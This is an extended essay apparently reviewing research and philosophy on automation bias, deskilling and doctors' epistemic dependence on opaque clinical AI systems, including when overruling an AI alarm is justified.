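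Advice can also change which errors people make while leaving their accuracy the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some saw an AI recommendation, which was right 70 per cent of the time. Others could explore the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation, and a control group had no AI. Benk and Miller analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell true from false from the amount of evidence they require before saying "true". Let H be the share of real themes that a participant accepts and F the share of false ones, and let Z convert each share into a position on the normal curve. Then:

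sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A participant who accepts 70 per cent of real themes and 10 per cent of false ones has a sensitivity of about 1.8 and a criterion of 0.38. Another who accepts 80 per cent of real themes and 17 per cent of false ones has the same sensitivity but a criterion of 0.06. If real and false themes are equally common, both participants are right about four times in five, but the second makes more false accusations and misses fewer real cases.

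Accuracy did not differ significantly between Benk and Miller's groups. But compared with the control group, a recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation had no significant effect. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but their participants began with a criterion of about 1.16, which means they were very reluctant to accept a theme, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is a harm depends on how serious it is to accept a false theme compared with missing a real one. Neither error matters in a word puzzle, but the difference could matter a great deal in a criminal investigation.

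### Machines and human advisers

In the aircraft experiment, cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials after advice from an AI and in 6.1 per cent after advice from a human analyst. The figures for the public were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment offers little support for the idea, implied by the term "automation bias", that people trust a machine more than a person.

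The cadets responded more to the adviser's credentials. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser was extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still undergoing testing. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Horowitz and Kahn designed the experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), whose full sample of 9,000 adults did switch more often on the better-tested adviser's advice. The researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so favouring the better-tested adviser, though sensible, could not help in this experiment.

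The AI label did make a difference in *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil and others' study of the cooperation game mentioned earlier. Simply knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. In the game, as Schreck, Klingbeil and Grüzner (2023) describe it in *Overtrust in Algorithms*, one player decides whether to hand over a sum of money, which then triples, and the partner decides whether to keep it all or return half. A player who hands over 10 euros gets back 15 if the partner shares and nothing otherwise, so handing over the money makes a profit on average only if the chance of sharing is above two-thirds.

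Players who thought their partner was very unlikely to share had a strong reason to keep their money. They received advice only once, so they had no experience showing that the adviser knew better. The advice may still have been right for some of them, since nobody could know what the partner would do. Schreck and colleagues accept this and treat willingness to follow counterintuitive advice as their sign of overtrust. The game therefore measures how readily people abandon their own judgment, and only indirectly how often they are wrong to do so.

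Differences between the two experiments might explain their results. Participants in the aircraft task had seen the aircraft, whereas players in the trust game had to predict a stranger's behaviour and may have thought an AI would be better at finding patterns in the stranger's past decisions. Neither result justifies a general claim that people prefer machines to human advisers.

### Evidence that builds up against the system

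Operators in real workplaces often see what happens after they follow a recommendation, so they might eventually notice if a system is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors notice. They asked 105 doctors to imagine treating a fictitious rare disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. Each doctor saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

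The AI's classification was meaningless, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The doctors nevertheless treated 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56 per cent of the others. The average doctor therefore withheld the drug from ten more patients in the second group, and about five fewer patients recovered as a result. Afterwards the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average rating was too high for the highly sensitive group, at 69.5, but almost exactly right for the group they had undertreated, at 51.

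In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The doctors gave it to 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

The label affected what evidence the doctors collected as well as how they interpreted it. Finding out whether a drug works requires comparing treated patients with untreated ones. A doctor who treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients saw what happened without the drug in only three. In both experiments, the rating for this group was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, as one would expect if doctors judged by the recoveries alone. An operator who almost always follows a system's advice will have the same difficulty finding out what would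 have happened otherwise.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have been reasonable to defer to the AI. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, medical training encourages them to rely on established classifications, and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. This defence works better for their treatment decisions than for their ratings, because by the end they had seen 60 outcomes and the researchers were asking them what the drug had done.

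The experiments also leave it unclear how much the AI contributed. Vinas and others had found the same pattern in 2025 with anonymous internet users, who saw patients with a similar false classification that the researchers had not attributed to an AI. The effect may therefore come from authoritative labels in general. People also often overrate useless treatments when most patients get better anyway, so although the AI may have caused the difference between the ratings of 68 and 47, both might have been far above zero without it.

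### Experience, workload and accountability

Experience seems to reduce reliance on advice without removing it. Rosbach and colleagues sorted their participants into four bands, from less than five years' experience to more than 15. The weight of advice was about 0.06 lower with each step up, or roughly 0.18 lower in the most experienced band than in the least. They point out that relying less on advice can also mean ignoring good advice. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' study had an average of more than ten years in practice, yet behaved much like the internet users in the earlier study. However, the disease was invented, so their experience gave them no knowledge of it to weigh against the label.

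Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but recommendations lowered their criterion as much as anyone else's. They conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their participants were members of the public who differed in their knowledge of word puzzles, so the study is weak evidence about experienced pathologists or pilots. Familiarity with AI is separate from knowledge of the task, and its effect may not change steadily as familiarity grows. Kahn and colleagues liken the pattern in the larger public sample to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are especially prone to overestimate their competence.

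Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, while those who were confident in their final, AI-assisted estimates tended to have moved further towards its advice. Seeing a precise number may have reassured them, or they may have followed the AI most closely when it seemed obviously right. Either way, an operator's confidence after seeing the advice is poor evidence that they judged independently.

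Attitudes to AI had mixed effects as well. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. Scepticism was bound to help on a task where most of the suggestions were wrong, and it would have done more harm with a reliable system. Vinas and colleagues found that neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of the system's reliability significantly affected how they treated patients.

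A heavy mental load appears to increase reliance, particularly on hard decisions. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* gauged how demanding each decision was from recordings of brain activity. People relied on AI appropriately when the load was low but tended to rely on it too much when it was high, and explanations made no significant difference. Time pressure has less consistent effects. The countdown raised the pathologists' average weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.54, but Rosbach and colleagues also cite work by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied less on automation when time was short.

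People also make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera quoted by Kahn and colleagues. Varying accuracy regularly reminds users to check. Improving the software may therefore not solve the problem, because it can weaken the habit of checking that would have caught the remaining errors.

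Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer automation-bias errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no important difference. The sum may have been too small, or the participants may already have been doing their best. It probably also matters which decisions people have to justify. If a hospital demands an explanation only when doctors overrule the software, they have a reason to comply with it. They would have a reason to check its advice if they could be asked about any decision.

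### What brief tasks and planted errors leave out

Many of the participants in this research have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) sorts experiments by their participants and tasks. Five of the studies that found automation bias used paid online workers who had no knowledge of the task or interest in it, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three that gave experts a task resembling their real work found much weaker evidence of the bias, and all four studies that found none also used experts on suitable tasks. Some of what researchers have measured may therefore be the behaviour of people who want to finish quickly and get paid. The pathologists' 7 per cent is harder to explain this way, since they were volunteers doing a familiar job. However, they worked without the patient's clinical background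 and knew that no treatment depended on their answers.

Researchers also have to make errors far more common than they would be in a good system. If a system erred once in a hundred cases, a participant would have to work through about 2,000 cases to see 20 errors, and the cadets' whole survey took a median of 12 minutes. The aircraft advice was wrong about half the time, and the doctors' patient labels carried no information. Frequent errors give participants more practice at spotting them and more reason to be suspicious, so the measured rates of following wrong advice could be too low for an operator who has worked for years with a system that almost never fails. The rates could also be too high, because a long run of nearly identical tasks may encourage people to stop checking.

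Most of the recent experiments measure only commission errors. Kahn and colleagues could not observe omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. Yet withholding advice can also mislead people, even when a system's designers intend it as caution. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians worked with software that sometimes withheld its prediction. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians missed a condition that was present.

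Lyndsay syndrome is fictitious, so misdiagnosing it could not harm a patient. The trust game put real money at risk, including a partner's, but none of these experiments could reproduce a doctor's fear of harming a patient or of explaining the harm to a family. That fear might make people check more carefully, or it might just as easily make them cling to the system's advice, because if they overruled it they would face the consequences alone.

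Most of these researchers also made sure participants could find the right answer. The aircraft's wings were visible in the easy rounds, the emissions tables were on the screen, and the recoveries appeared one by one. Without such evidence, the researchers could not have called a wrong answer a bias. Their results therefore apply to people who could have caught the error, and do not show what a doctor should do about an alarm she has no time to check.

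## Depending on a system one cannot check

A doctor with no time to check an alarm must either act on a claim she cannot test or act against it. Her situation is an extreme form of a common one. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig noted that he believed, without evidence of his own, that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one belief, but life was too short to do it for all of them.

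### Good reasons at second hand

In Hardwig's definition of this kind of dependence, person A has good reasons to believe a claim, and person B lacks those reasons but has good reasons to believe that A has them. B's reasons are about A, for example that A has spent years investigating the subject. Hardwig doesn't count them as evidence for the claim itself, because the case for the claim gets no stronger when B finds out about A's evidence. A chain of people who rely on one another is therefore sound only if someone at the end of it has the evidence.

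B may also be unable to carry out A's investigation, judge its quality or even understand it. Hardwig held that B's belief can still be rational, and that B would usually be irrational to reject it, because people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. A layperson can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is good. The layperson may have to accept that it is not, "even though it still seems good to him". Experts depend on others in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, and he remarked that many contributors to such a paper will not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

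He allowed some exceptions. It can be rational to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. When the best experts disagree, a layperson must suspend belief or settle the matter on an admittedly non-rational basis. A doctor in intensive care can suspend belief too, but she still has to decide whether to treat the patient.

Software fits Hardwig's definition imperfectly. A warning system has not investigated anything, and it is doubtful that it has reasons. The engineers who tested it have evidence of how often its alarms are right, but they know nothing about this particular patient. Perhaps nobody at the end of the chain has evidence that the patient's circulation is about to fail. The system could also be seen as an instrument, like a thermometer, whose alarm is itself evidence because failure is more likely after an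 alarm than without one. Either way, the doctor has good reason to take the alarm seriously but cannot assess how the system got from the measurements to the warning.

### The artificial epistemic niche

Hardwig's layperson can at least ask other people. In 1998, van den Hoven described workplaces where that is impossible. *How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby, 2009) sets out van den Hoven's four conditions, which are together sufficient to make a workplace an artificial epistemic niche.

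Users cannot inspect the system, either because they have no access to what its computers are doing or because there is too much to follow. The circulatory-failure system meets this condition because the doctor in the imagined case cannot retrace the calculation, even though the screen names the measurements that contributed most to the score.

Users are also under pressure because they must decide in very little time and cannot get outside help. This is true of the imagined doctor, but often not of doctors using the real system, who usually have more time.

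The third condition is that the system may contain errors. Van den Hoven lists mistakes in the system's model of the world, brittleness, programming bugs, the limits of testing, and unpredictable behaviour that emerges when systems interact. The false alarms after brain surgery probably reflect a mistake in the system's model, since its definition of circulatory failure suits those patients badly.

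An intensive-care doctor using an AI risk score cannot test it in the ways people usually test an expert. A patient who doubts a cardiologist can ask her to explain her concern, raise an objection and then see another cardiologist. The doctor cannot question the score, and would have to decide before a colleague could review the case.

Van den Hoven called a user "epistemically enslaved" to a system if the user depends on it epistemically and is "narrowly embedded" in a niche that includes the system. His term for the technology, "expert information system", is broader than "decision-support system" because it includes software that supplies facts without making recommendations.

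### From dependence to lost autonomy

Van den Hoven justified the word "enslaved" by arguing that these users lack intellectual autonomy, since they do not know the grounds for the claims they take to be true. Without that autonomy, they cannot decide for themselves what to do or fully justify their actions to others. Both abilities are part of what makes someone an autonomous moral person. He concluded that enslaved users lose that status, which affects whether anyone may blame them.

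The argument also assumes that people cannot freely choose what they believe. Most philosophers agree, rejecting the opposite view, called doxastic voluntarism. Nobody can decide to believe that it is raining while looking at a clear sky, even for a large reward. Van den Hoven added that operators are trained to treat the system's picture of the world as accurate. As Rooksby reconstructs his reasoning, an operator in a niche therefore has no choice but to believe whatever the system reports.

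Rooksby's first objection is that on this definition almost everyone is enslaved to something. Drivers usually cannot evaluate their mechanic's work, the mechanic may have made a mistake, and they lack the skill to cross-examine him. She depends in the same way on the people who made her power tools and glasses. She argues that the fourth condition follows from the other three, and that ordinary dependence on experts already involves two of those. Enslavement is then just epistemic dependence plus pressure to decide quickly, which is a common combination. She also does not think it matters much that the expert is a machine, since people have always relied on equipment that occasionally fails, and the designer or builder is not always at fault.

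This objection counts against the word but does less to answer the worry behind it. The pressure condition matters a great deal, because a driver who suspects the mechanic can take the car to another garage next week, while the intensive-care doctor has to decide now. The driver's dependence can also be harmless because nobody expects drivers to check their mechanic's work. But hospitals keep a doctor in charge of the alarm partly to catch its errors, and the same kind of dependence can defeat that purpose.

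Rooksby considers her second objection the more substantial. Even if people cannot choose their beliefs, it does not follow that a system can force beliefs on them. Drivers usually believe their petrol gauge, with good reason, but they can doubt it. Rooksby imagines a worker in an airport control tower who sees a plane heading towards a runway that the system shows as clear. The worker believes that the runway is not clear and has no time to consult anyone, yet may go along with the system because it is generally far more reliable than the worker.

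Rooksby describes this using a distinction from L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). Believing a claim means feeling that it is true, while accepting it means deciding to use it as a premise in reasoning and action, whether or not it feels true. The controller accepts that the runway is clear without believing it. If her decision led to a crash, she could argue that deferring to the system was rational, but not that the system had compelled her.

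Van den Hoven's premise arguably supports Rooksby. If people cannot choose their beliefs, the controller cannot stop believing the plane is there just because a screen shows otherwise.

However, the case is a poor example of rational deference. The system's general reliability matters less than how often it is right when a controller can see a plane heading for the runway. A collision is also far worse than a needless delay. If it were 10,000 times as bad, deferring to the system would make sense only if the system were right in more than 9,999 out of 10,000 such cases. A controller who deferred because of its general record would be showing strong automation bias.

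Rooksby then grants, for the sake of argument, that an operator must take the system's information as true, but the operator may still be free to choose how to act on it. In a case that van den Hoven discussed, French police officers shot and killed a driver after a computer wrongly listed the car as stolen. The officers may have had no way to question the listing, but it contained no instruction to shoot. By the same reasoning, an alarm that only predicts circulatory failure leaves the doctor more freedom to choose a response than one that specifies a drug and a dose. In the imagined case, the lack of time removes most of that freedom, because the doctor must start the drugs now or leave the patient without them.

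### What the doctor can still say

In the abstract of his paper, van den Hoven distinguished limits on how users acquire beliefs from limits on how they can justify those beliefs afterwards. Rooksby's objections mainly weaken the claim about acquiring beliefs and leave the claim about justifying them largely intact. A doctor who accepts an alarm without believing it has made a free decision, but if the patient's family asks why she gave the drug, she can cite only the system's record.

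Hardwig would probably not have found this alarming. Like van den Hoven, he traced the ideal of thinking for oneself to Kant, but he called it a "romantic ideal which is thoroughly unrealistic". He thought second-hand justification is often the best a rational person can have. He also argued that people know much of science only "vicariously", without having the evidence themselves. The alternative, he thought, was to say that only the scientific community as a whole knows it.

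*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (2025) considers an opaque AI system that predicts whether a patient's breast cancer will return. It argues that doctors' knowledge suffers because the system may malfunction, they cannot check its output and the stakes are high. Doctors rarely have to act on such a prediction within minutes, so the case suggests that the problem does not depend entirely on time pressure. Extra time helps only if doctors can do something useful with it, such as order another test.

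The disagreement is partly about how much knowledge a decision requires. Hardwig loses little if he is wrong about his carburettor. A doctor who gives a dangerous drug may need more than a rational belief, but requiring her to understand the prediction could mean ignoring the most accurate information available. If she depends on the system, she therefore lacks a first-hand justification, whether or not she also lacks knowledge. She can still doubt the prediction and weigh any specific reason she has for doubting it.

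### Dependence that deepens with use

At first an operator may be able to check a system but rarely have time. If the skill fades through lack of use, the same operator may later be unable to check it even with plenty of time. Researchers call this loss deskilling. The best-known recent evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen. Doctors' performance is fairly easy to measure by the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

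*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

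Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who regularly use the software become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI assistance. But their own study compared two periods that differed in more than the use of the software. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said the heavier workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

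In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the 734 patients they examined with the software. This was still below their earlier unaided rate, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. If the software caused the whole decline in their unaided rate, using it made up for only about half of that decline. But a heavier workload could equally have lowered both later rates, so these results do not show whether the software was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

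Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), a group that included intensive-care doctors and the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, accepted the finding in a letter but called it "skill reallocation". For example, doctors who no longer need to watch every frame for polyps may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining. They argued that this reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or misleading. Nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had improved at anything else. In their reply, the Polish researchers said that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and could not draw definitive conclusions.

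A larger Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Share of examinations with such a polyp | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
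|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using the software was statistically significant. The trial does not rule out a modest loss of skill, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points from the first phase to the last.

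Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies asked different questions. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Any loss may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be reassuring about their underlying skills but of little help to a hospital, because operators normally have to catch a system's errors while they are using it every day.

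Two other studies give some reason for optimism. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises one in which 53 doctors worked with and without such software over three years. In the unaided examinations, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others did not change significantly. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with the software later performed better than conventionally trained ones, but the study included only six doctors. Deskilling in colonoscopy is thus a plausible risk that one study supports and the larger studies since then have not confirmed.

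None of this research directly tested whether doctors became worse at noticing the software's mistakes. If they did, deference would become more rational as their skill declined. The operator described earlier objects to 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of right ones, so when the system errs once in a hundred cases, 14 per cent of the objections are correct. If lack of practice changes those rates to 60 and 10 per cent, only about 6 per cent of the objections are correct. The operator then has better reason to comply, and so gets even less practice. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in which Ezekiel Emanuel and others cite deskilling as one reason why doctors who oversee a superior system may make care worse. Hospitals partly control how much unaided practice doctors get, but Emanuel and the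 others treat the decline as a fact about doctors.

### Error rates and explanations

Operators who cannot check a recommendation might still know how often the system is wrong. Hardwig considered a similar remedy, asking other experts about the first one, and concluded that it only extends the dependence, because the person asking now relies on the other experts' judgment. Similarly, a doctor who uses a published error rate relies on whoever measured it. This is still an improvement, because researchers have months to test the system and can find out what happened to the patients, which a doctor cannot do in the minutes available for a decision.

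But an error rate measured in one place may not apply in another. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when independent researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 perfectly separates patients who develop sepsis from those who do not. Doctors may notice one absurd prediction, but Sánchez notes that routine use had not revealed that the model's overall accuracy was declining.

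Even a correct rate is an average over some group, and every patient belongs to many groups. The circulatory-failure system's alarms were right much less often in neurosurgical patients than in others. A neurosurgical patient who also has a severe infection might resemble either group more closely, and there may be too few such patients to measure a separate rate. The doctor then needs medical knowledge to judge which figure applies.

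Explanations can help more, because a doctor who knows little about the model still knows a great deal about the body, so she is not a layperson in Hardwig's sense. If the screen shows that lactate contributed most to the alarm, she can ask whether something else might have raised the patient's lactate. The patient's recent brain operation gives her an answer independent of the system. Such an explanation reduces her dependence by directing her to evidence she can judge.

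Other explanations still leave the doctor depending on something she cannot check. She cannot tell from a list of the most influential measurements whether the model gave them the right weight, and she has to trust that the list accurately reflects the calculation. Benk and Miller's experiment suggests that an explanation can also make a recommendation more persuasive without making people more accurate. And a doctor with three minutes may not have time to read an explanation.

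*Caveat Usor*, a paper on trust in AI, describes an attitude that would suit such a doctor. Users may stop questioning a system as long as they remain ready to start again when they see signs of malfunction. They do not need to search for these signs, because constant searching would be incompatible with trust. But a false alarm often looks exactly like a true one, so users have to know in advance what counts as a sign.

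Operators can learn about a system's errors outside the niche, since, as Rooksby observes, most people who work with such systems are not under pressure all day and have time to think about how the systems work and where they behave oddly. A doctor who has already read that the alarm is unreliable after brain surgery can use that knowledge when she has no time to look anything up. If the patient fits no known pattern of error, the doctor has only the system's record to go on, and Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) argue in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications* that she may then be morally obliged to comply.

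## The argument that overruling is a moral risk

Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven argue that the doctor has this obligation because she cannot assess the alarm at the bedside. Refusing to comply would be "a moral risk that cannot be justified then and there", meaning that she would risk causing serious harm by a choice she could not justify when she made it. They call her dependence on the system harmful when her inability to assess the alarm obliges her to comply.

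Pozzi and van den Hoven had published the earlier steps of the reasoning in 2023. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a system gives the best support available, its operator has a moral reason to follow its recommendations.
2. The operator may overrule a recommendation only on solid grounds that are independent of the system.
3. In an artificial epistemic niche, the operator often cannot obtain such grounds, or cannot weigh them in time.
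4. An operator who overrules without such grounds takes a moral risk that he or she cannot justify then and there.
5. The operator is therefore obliged to comply, and this obligation makes the dependence harmful.

The argument's conclusion is meant as a sign, rather than as advice to obey machines, that something is wrong with the workplace, since doctors in this position have "very little space to think critically and take genuine moral responsibility". But people can accept most of the steps and draw a different lesson. Those who favour deference can accept the obligation and deny that it is harmful, while those who trust clinical judgment can deny that the obligation exists.

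### Reliability as a ground for trust

The first step is more plausible if the system has proved better than its operators at the question they face, as in the imagined hospital. Being advanced is not enough, because the most advanced software in a hospital may be less accurate than its doctors. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma complain that researchers often exaggerate the accuracy of medical AI and are too quick to treat a system that performs well as an expert.

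Even then, the doctor cannot see how the system reached its result, and some critics think that nobody should trust an opaque system with decisions about patients. Durán and Jongsma (2021) give the best-developed reply in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them. Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If its doses have been right most of the time, medical staff are justified in trusting the next one without having to follow the calculation.

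On this view, evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm. Developers can compare the system's answers with known solutions and experimental data. They can also test whether a result reflects the core of the model or only one of its simplifications. Further evidence comes from the history of successful and failed implementations and from expert judgment.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can replace this evidence, because a program that explains another's results may be just as opaque. They still count such explanations as one more indicator of reliability.

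A good record gives the doctor a reason to believe the alarm, even though the record concerns thousands of other patients and she has to treat this one. Her impression that the patient looks stable also depends on other patients, namely those who looked similar and did well. If averages gave no reason in a single case, clinical experience would give none either. The reason to believe the alarm weakens, however, if she learns something that sets this patient apart from those in the record.

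How much it should weaken is a neglected question. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) observes that research on decision support mainly explains how users come to trust systems and how trust affects their reliance, and that this research has paid less attention to whether a specific recommendation deserves reliance. Durán and Jongsma's formal definition does not settle the question either, because it requires only that a reliable system's next results be more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. A system could easily meet that standard and still be less accurate than the doctor.

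Durán and Jongsma also hold that justified trust in a result is necessary for acting on it but not sufficient. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety. Others, also for safety, would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can believe the prediction, and the doctors who wait have not overruled it.

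The first step therefore conflates a reason to believe a prediction with a reason to carry out a treatment. The circulatory-failure alarm gives the doctor a reason to believe the prediction. To justify giving the drugs, somebody must also judge how much risk from them is acceptable for a given reduction in the risk from circulatory failure. If the hospital has already made that judgment in a protocol, the doctor is deferring to the protocol as well as to the software.

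### When doctor and system disagree

A system's general record also doesn't show that a competent person disagrees with it in this case. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020) discussed a dermatologist and an algorithm that diagnose a skin lesion differently but with similar confidence. As Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma explain, Grote and Berens thought it hard to say how much weight the dermatologist should give the algorithm without knowing how it arrives at its results. They still considered it reasonable to defer, because experts' opinions had probably gone into training and validating the algorithm.

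Durán and Jongsma could agree that the dermatologist and the algorithm are both trustworthy, but the dermatologist would still not know whether to follow the algorithm or their own judgment. If two human dermatologists disagreed, each could point to what they had seen, and one might realise that they had missed something. The algorithm gives only a confidence score, which may not be comparable to the dermatologist's own confidence because neural networks are often overconfident. So reliability can justify trust in an opaque system, but opacity makes it harder to resolve a particular disagreement.

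The appeal to experts' opinions suits an algorithm that learned from images labelled by specialists, because deferring to it is a little like deferring to a panel of specialists. The appeal doesn't apply to the circulatory-failure system, which learned from records of what happened to patients. The case for deferring to that system depends on how often its predictions are correct.

A more useful figure would be how often the system is right when a competent doctor disagrees with it. This can be far lower than its overall accuracy, as in the earlier example of an operator who was right more often than the system. A hospital could measure this by asking doctors for their opinion before they see the system's. Until it does, a doctor who defers when she disagrees with the system is relying on a record made up mostly of cases in which she would have agreed with it.

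Kempt and Nagel (2022) proposed that a doctor who disagrees with an AI diagnosis should have to consult another doctor. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma object that a patient with a clot in the lung may not be able to wait, and that the second doctor might recommend a third treatment. The objection about time is decisive in a niche, where outside help is unavailable. The objection about a third treatment is weaker, because a second doctor who suggests a new option may have noticed something the first missed.

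### What counts as an independent ground

The second step requires grounds independent of the system. If the system has already taken the patient's blood pressure into account, a doctor who doubts the alarm because the pressure looks acceptable is counting the same evidence twice, and probably weighing it less well than the system did. But if she sees that the pressure sensor has come loose, she knows something the system could not take into account.

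Philosophers call such information a defeater. Some defeaters count against the data or reasoning behind a conclusion. A loose sensor or a recent brain operation makes the alarm less credible, but does not show that the patient's circulation is sound. Other defeaters count against the conclusion itself, as when a patient predicted to collapse soon is sitting up and talking.

Whether a visible sign like this is enough depends partly on what it means to treat a system as an authority. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma quote the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, on which an authority's opinion gives people a reason to disregard other relevant evidence. Lange calls the corresponding view of AI "AI Preemptionism". A doctor who accepted it would disregard the fact that the patient is chatting, because the alarm would have replaced her own reasons. The view has some appeal, since people who mix their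 own judgment with a better judge's often do worse than if they had simply followed the better judge.

Lange rejects it, arguing that the usual objections to such deference become more serious when the authority is an AI system. The system is opaque, its authority tends to reinforce itself, and it lacks the signs that help people notice when a human expert is failing. On his own view, which he calls the total evidence view, the chatting patient still counts as evidence, though perhaps weak evidence.

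If Lange is right, how much evidence makes a ground "solid" depends on how reliable the alarm is and how bad each mistake would be. A modest sign could justify overruling an alarm that is right three times in ten and calls for a dangerous drug, but not one that is right 99 times in a hundred. The second step is acceptable if "solid" means strong enough to make overruling the better choice, which partial evidence can be, but it is too strict if "solid" means proof, which doctors rarely have for anything they decide in minutes.

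Experienced doctors also have hunches they cannot put into words. Bjerring and Busch (2021), whose views Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma discuss, think a doctor should normally bring her verdict into line with a superior system's. They allow that medical know-how may help explain how a doctor "can be excused" for departing from the system's verdict. An excuse is weaker than a justification because it implies that the doctor did the wrong thing, even though she does not deserve blame. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma object that this view makes the trained clinical eye a subordinate source of knowledge from the start.

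Durán and Jongsma's defence of opaque algorithms gives the hunch some support. If a good record can justify trust in a calculation that nobody can follow, it can also justify trust in a hunch that nobody can explain. But developers test algorithms, while hospitals seldom record hunches and check them against what happened. If a doctor could show that patients she "felt" were stable had nearly always stayed stable, she would have an independent ground as good as the system's record. Feeling sure is not enough, and memory is a poor substitute for a record because people tend to remember the hunches that came true.

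Sometimes independent evidence is available but institutions give it too little credit. Pozzi and van den Hoven mention systems that predict whether a patient will misuse opioids. Doctors often treat these predictions as more credible by default than the patient's account. A patient who explains why she has prescriptions from three clinics may be offering the independent grounds that the second step requires. If a doctor dismisses her explanation because of the score, the niche has not deprived the doctor of those grounds.

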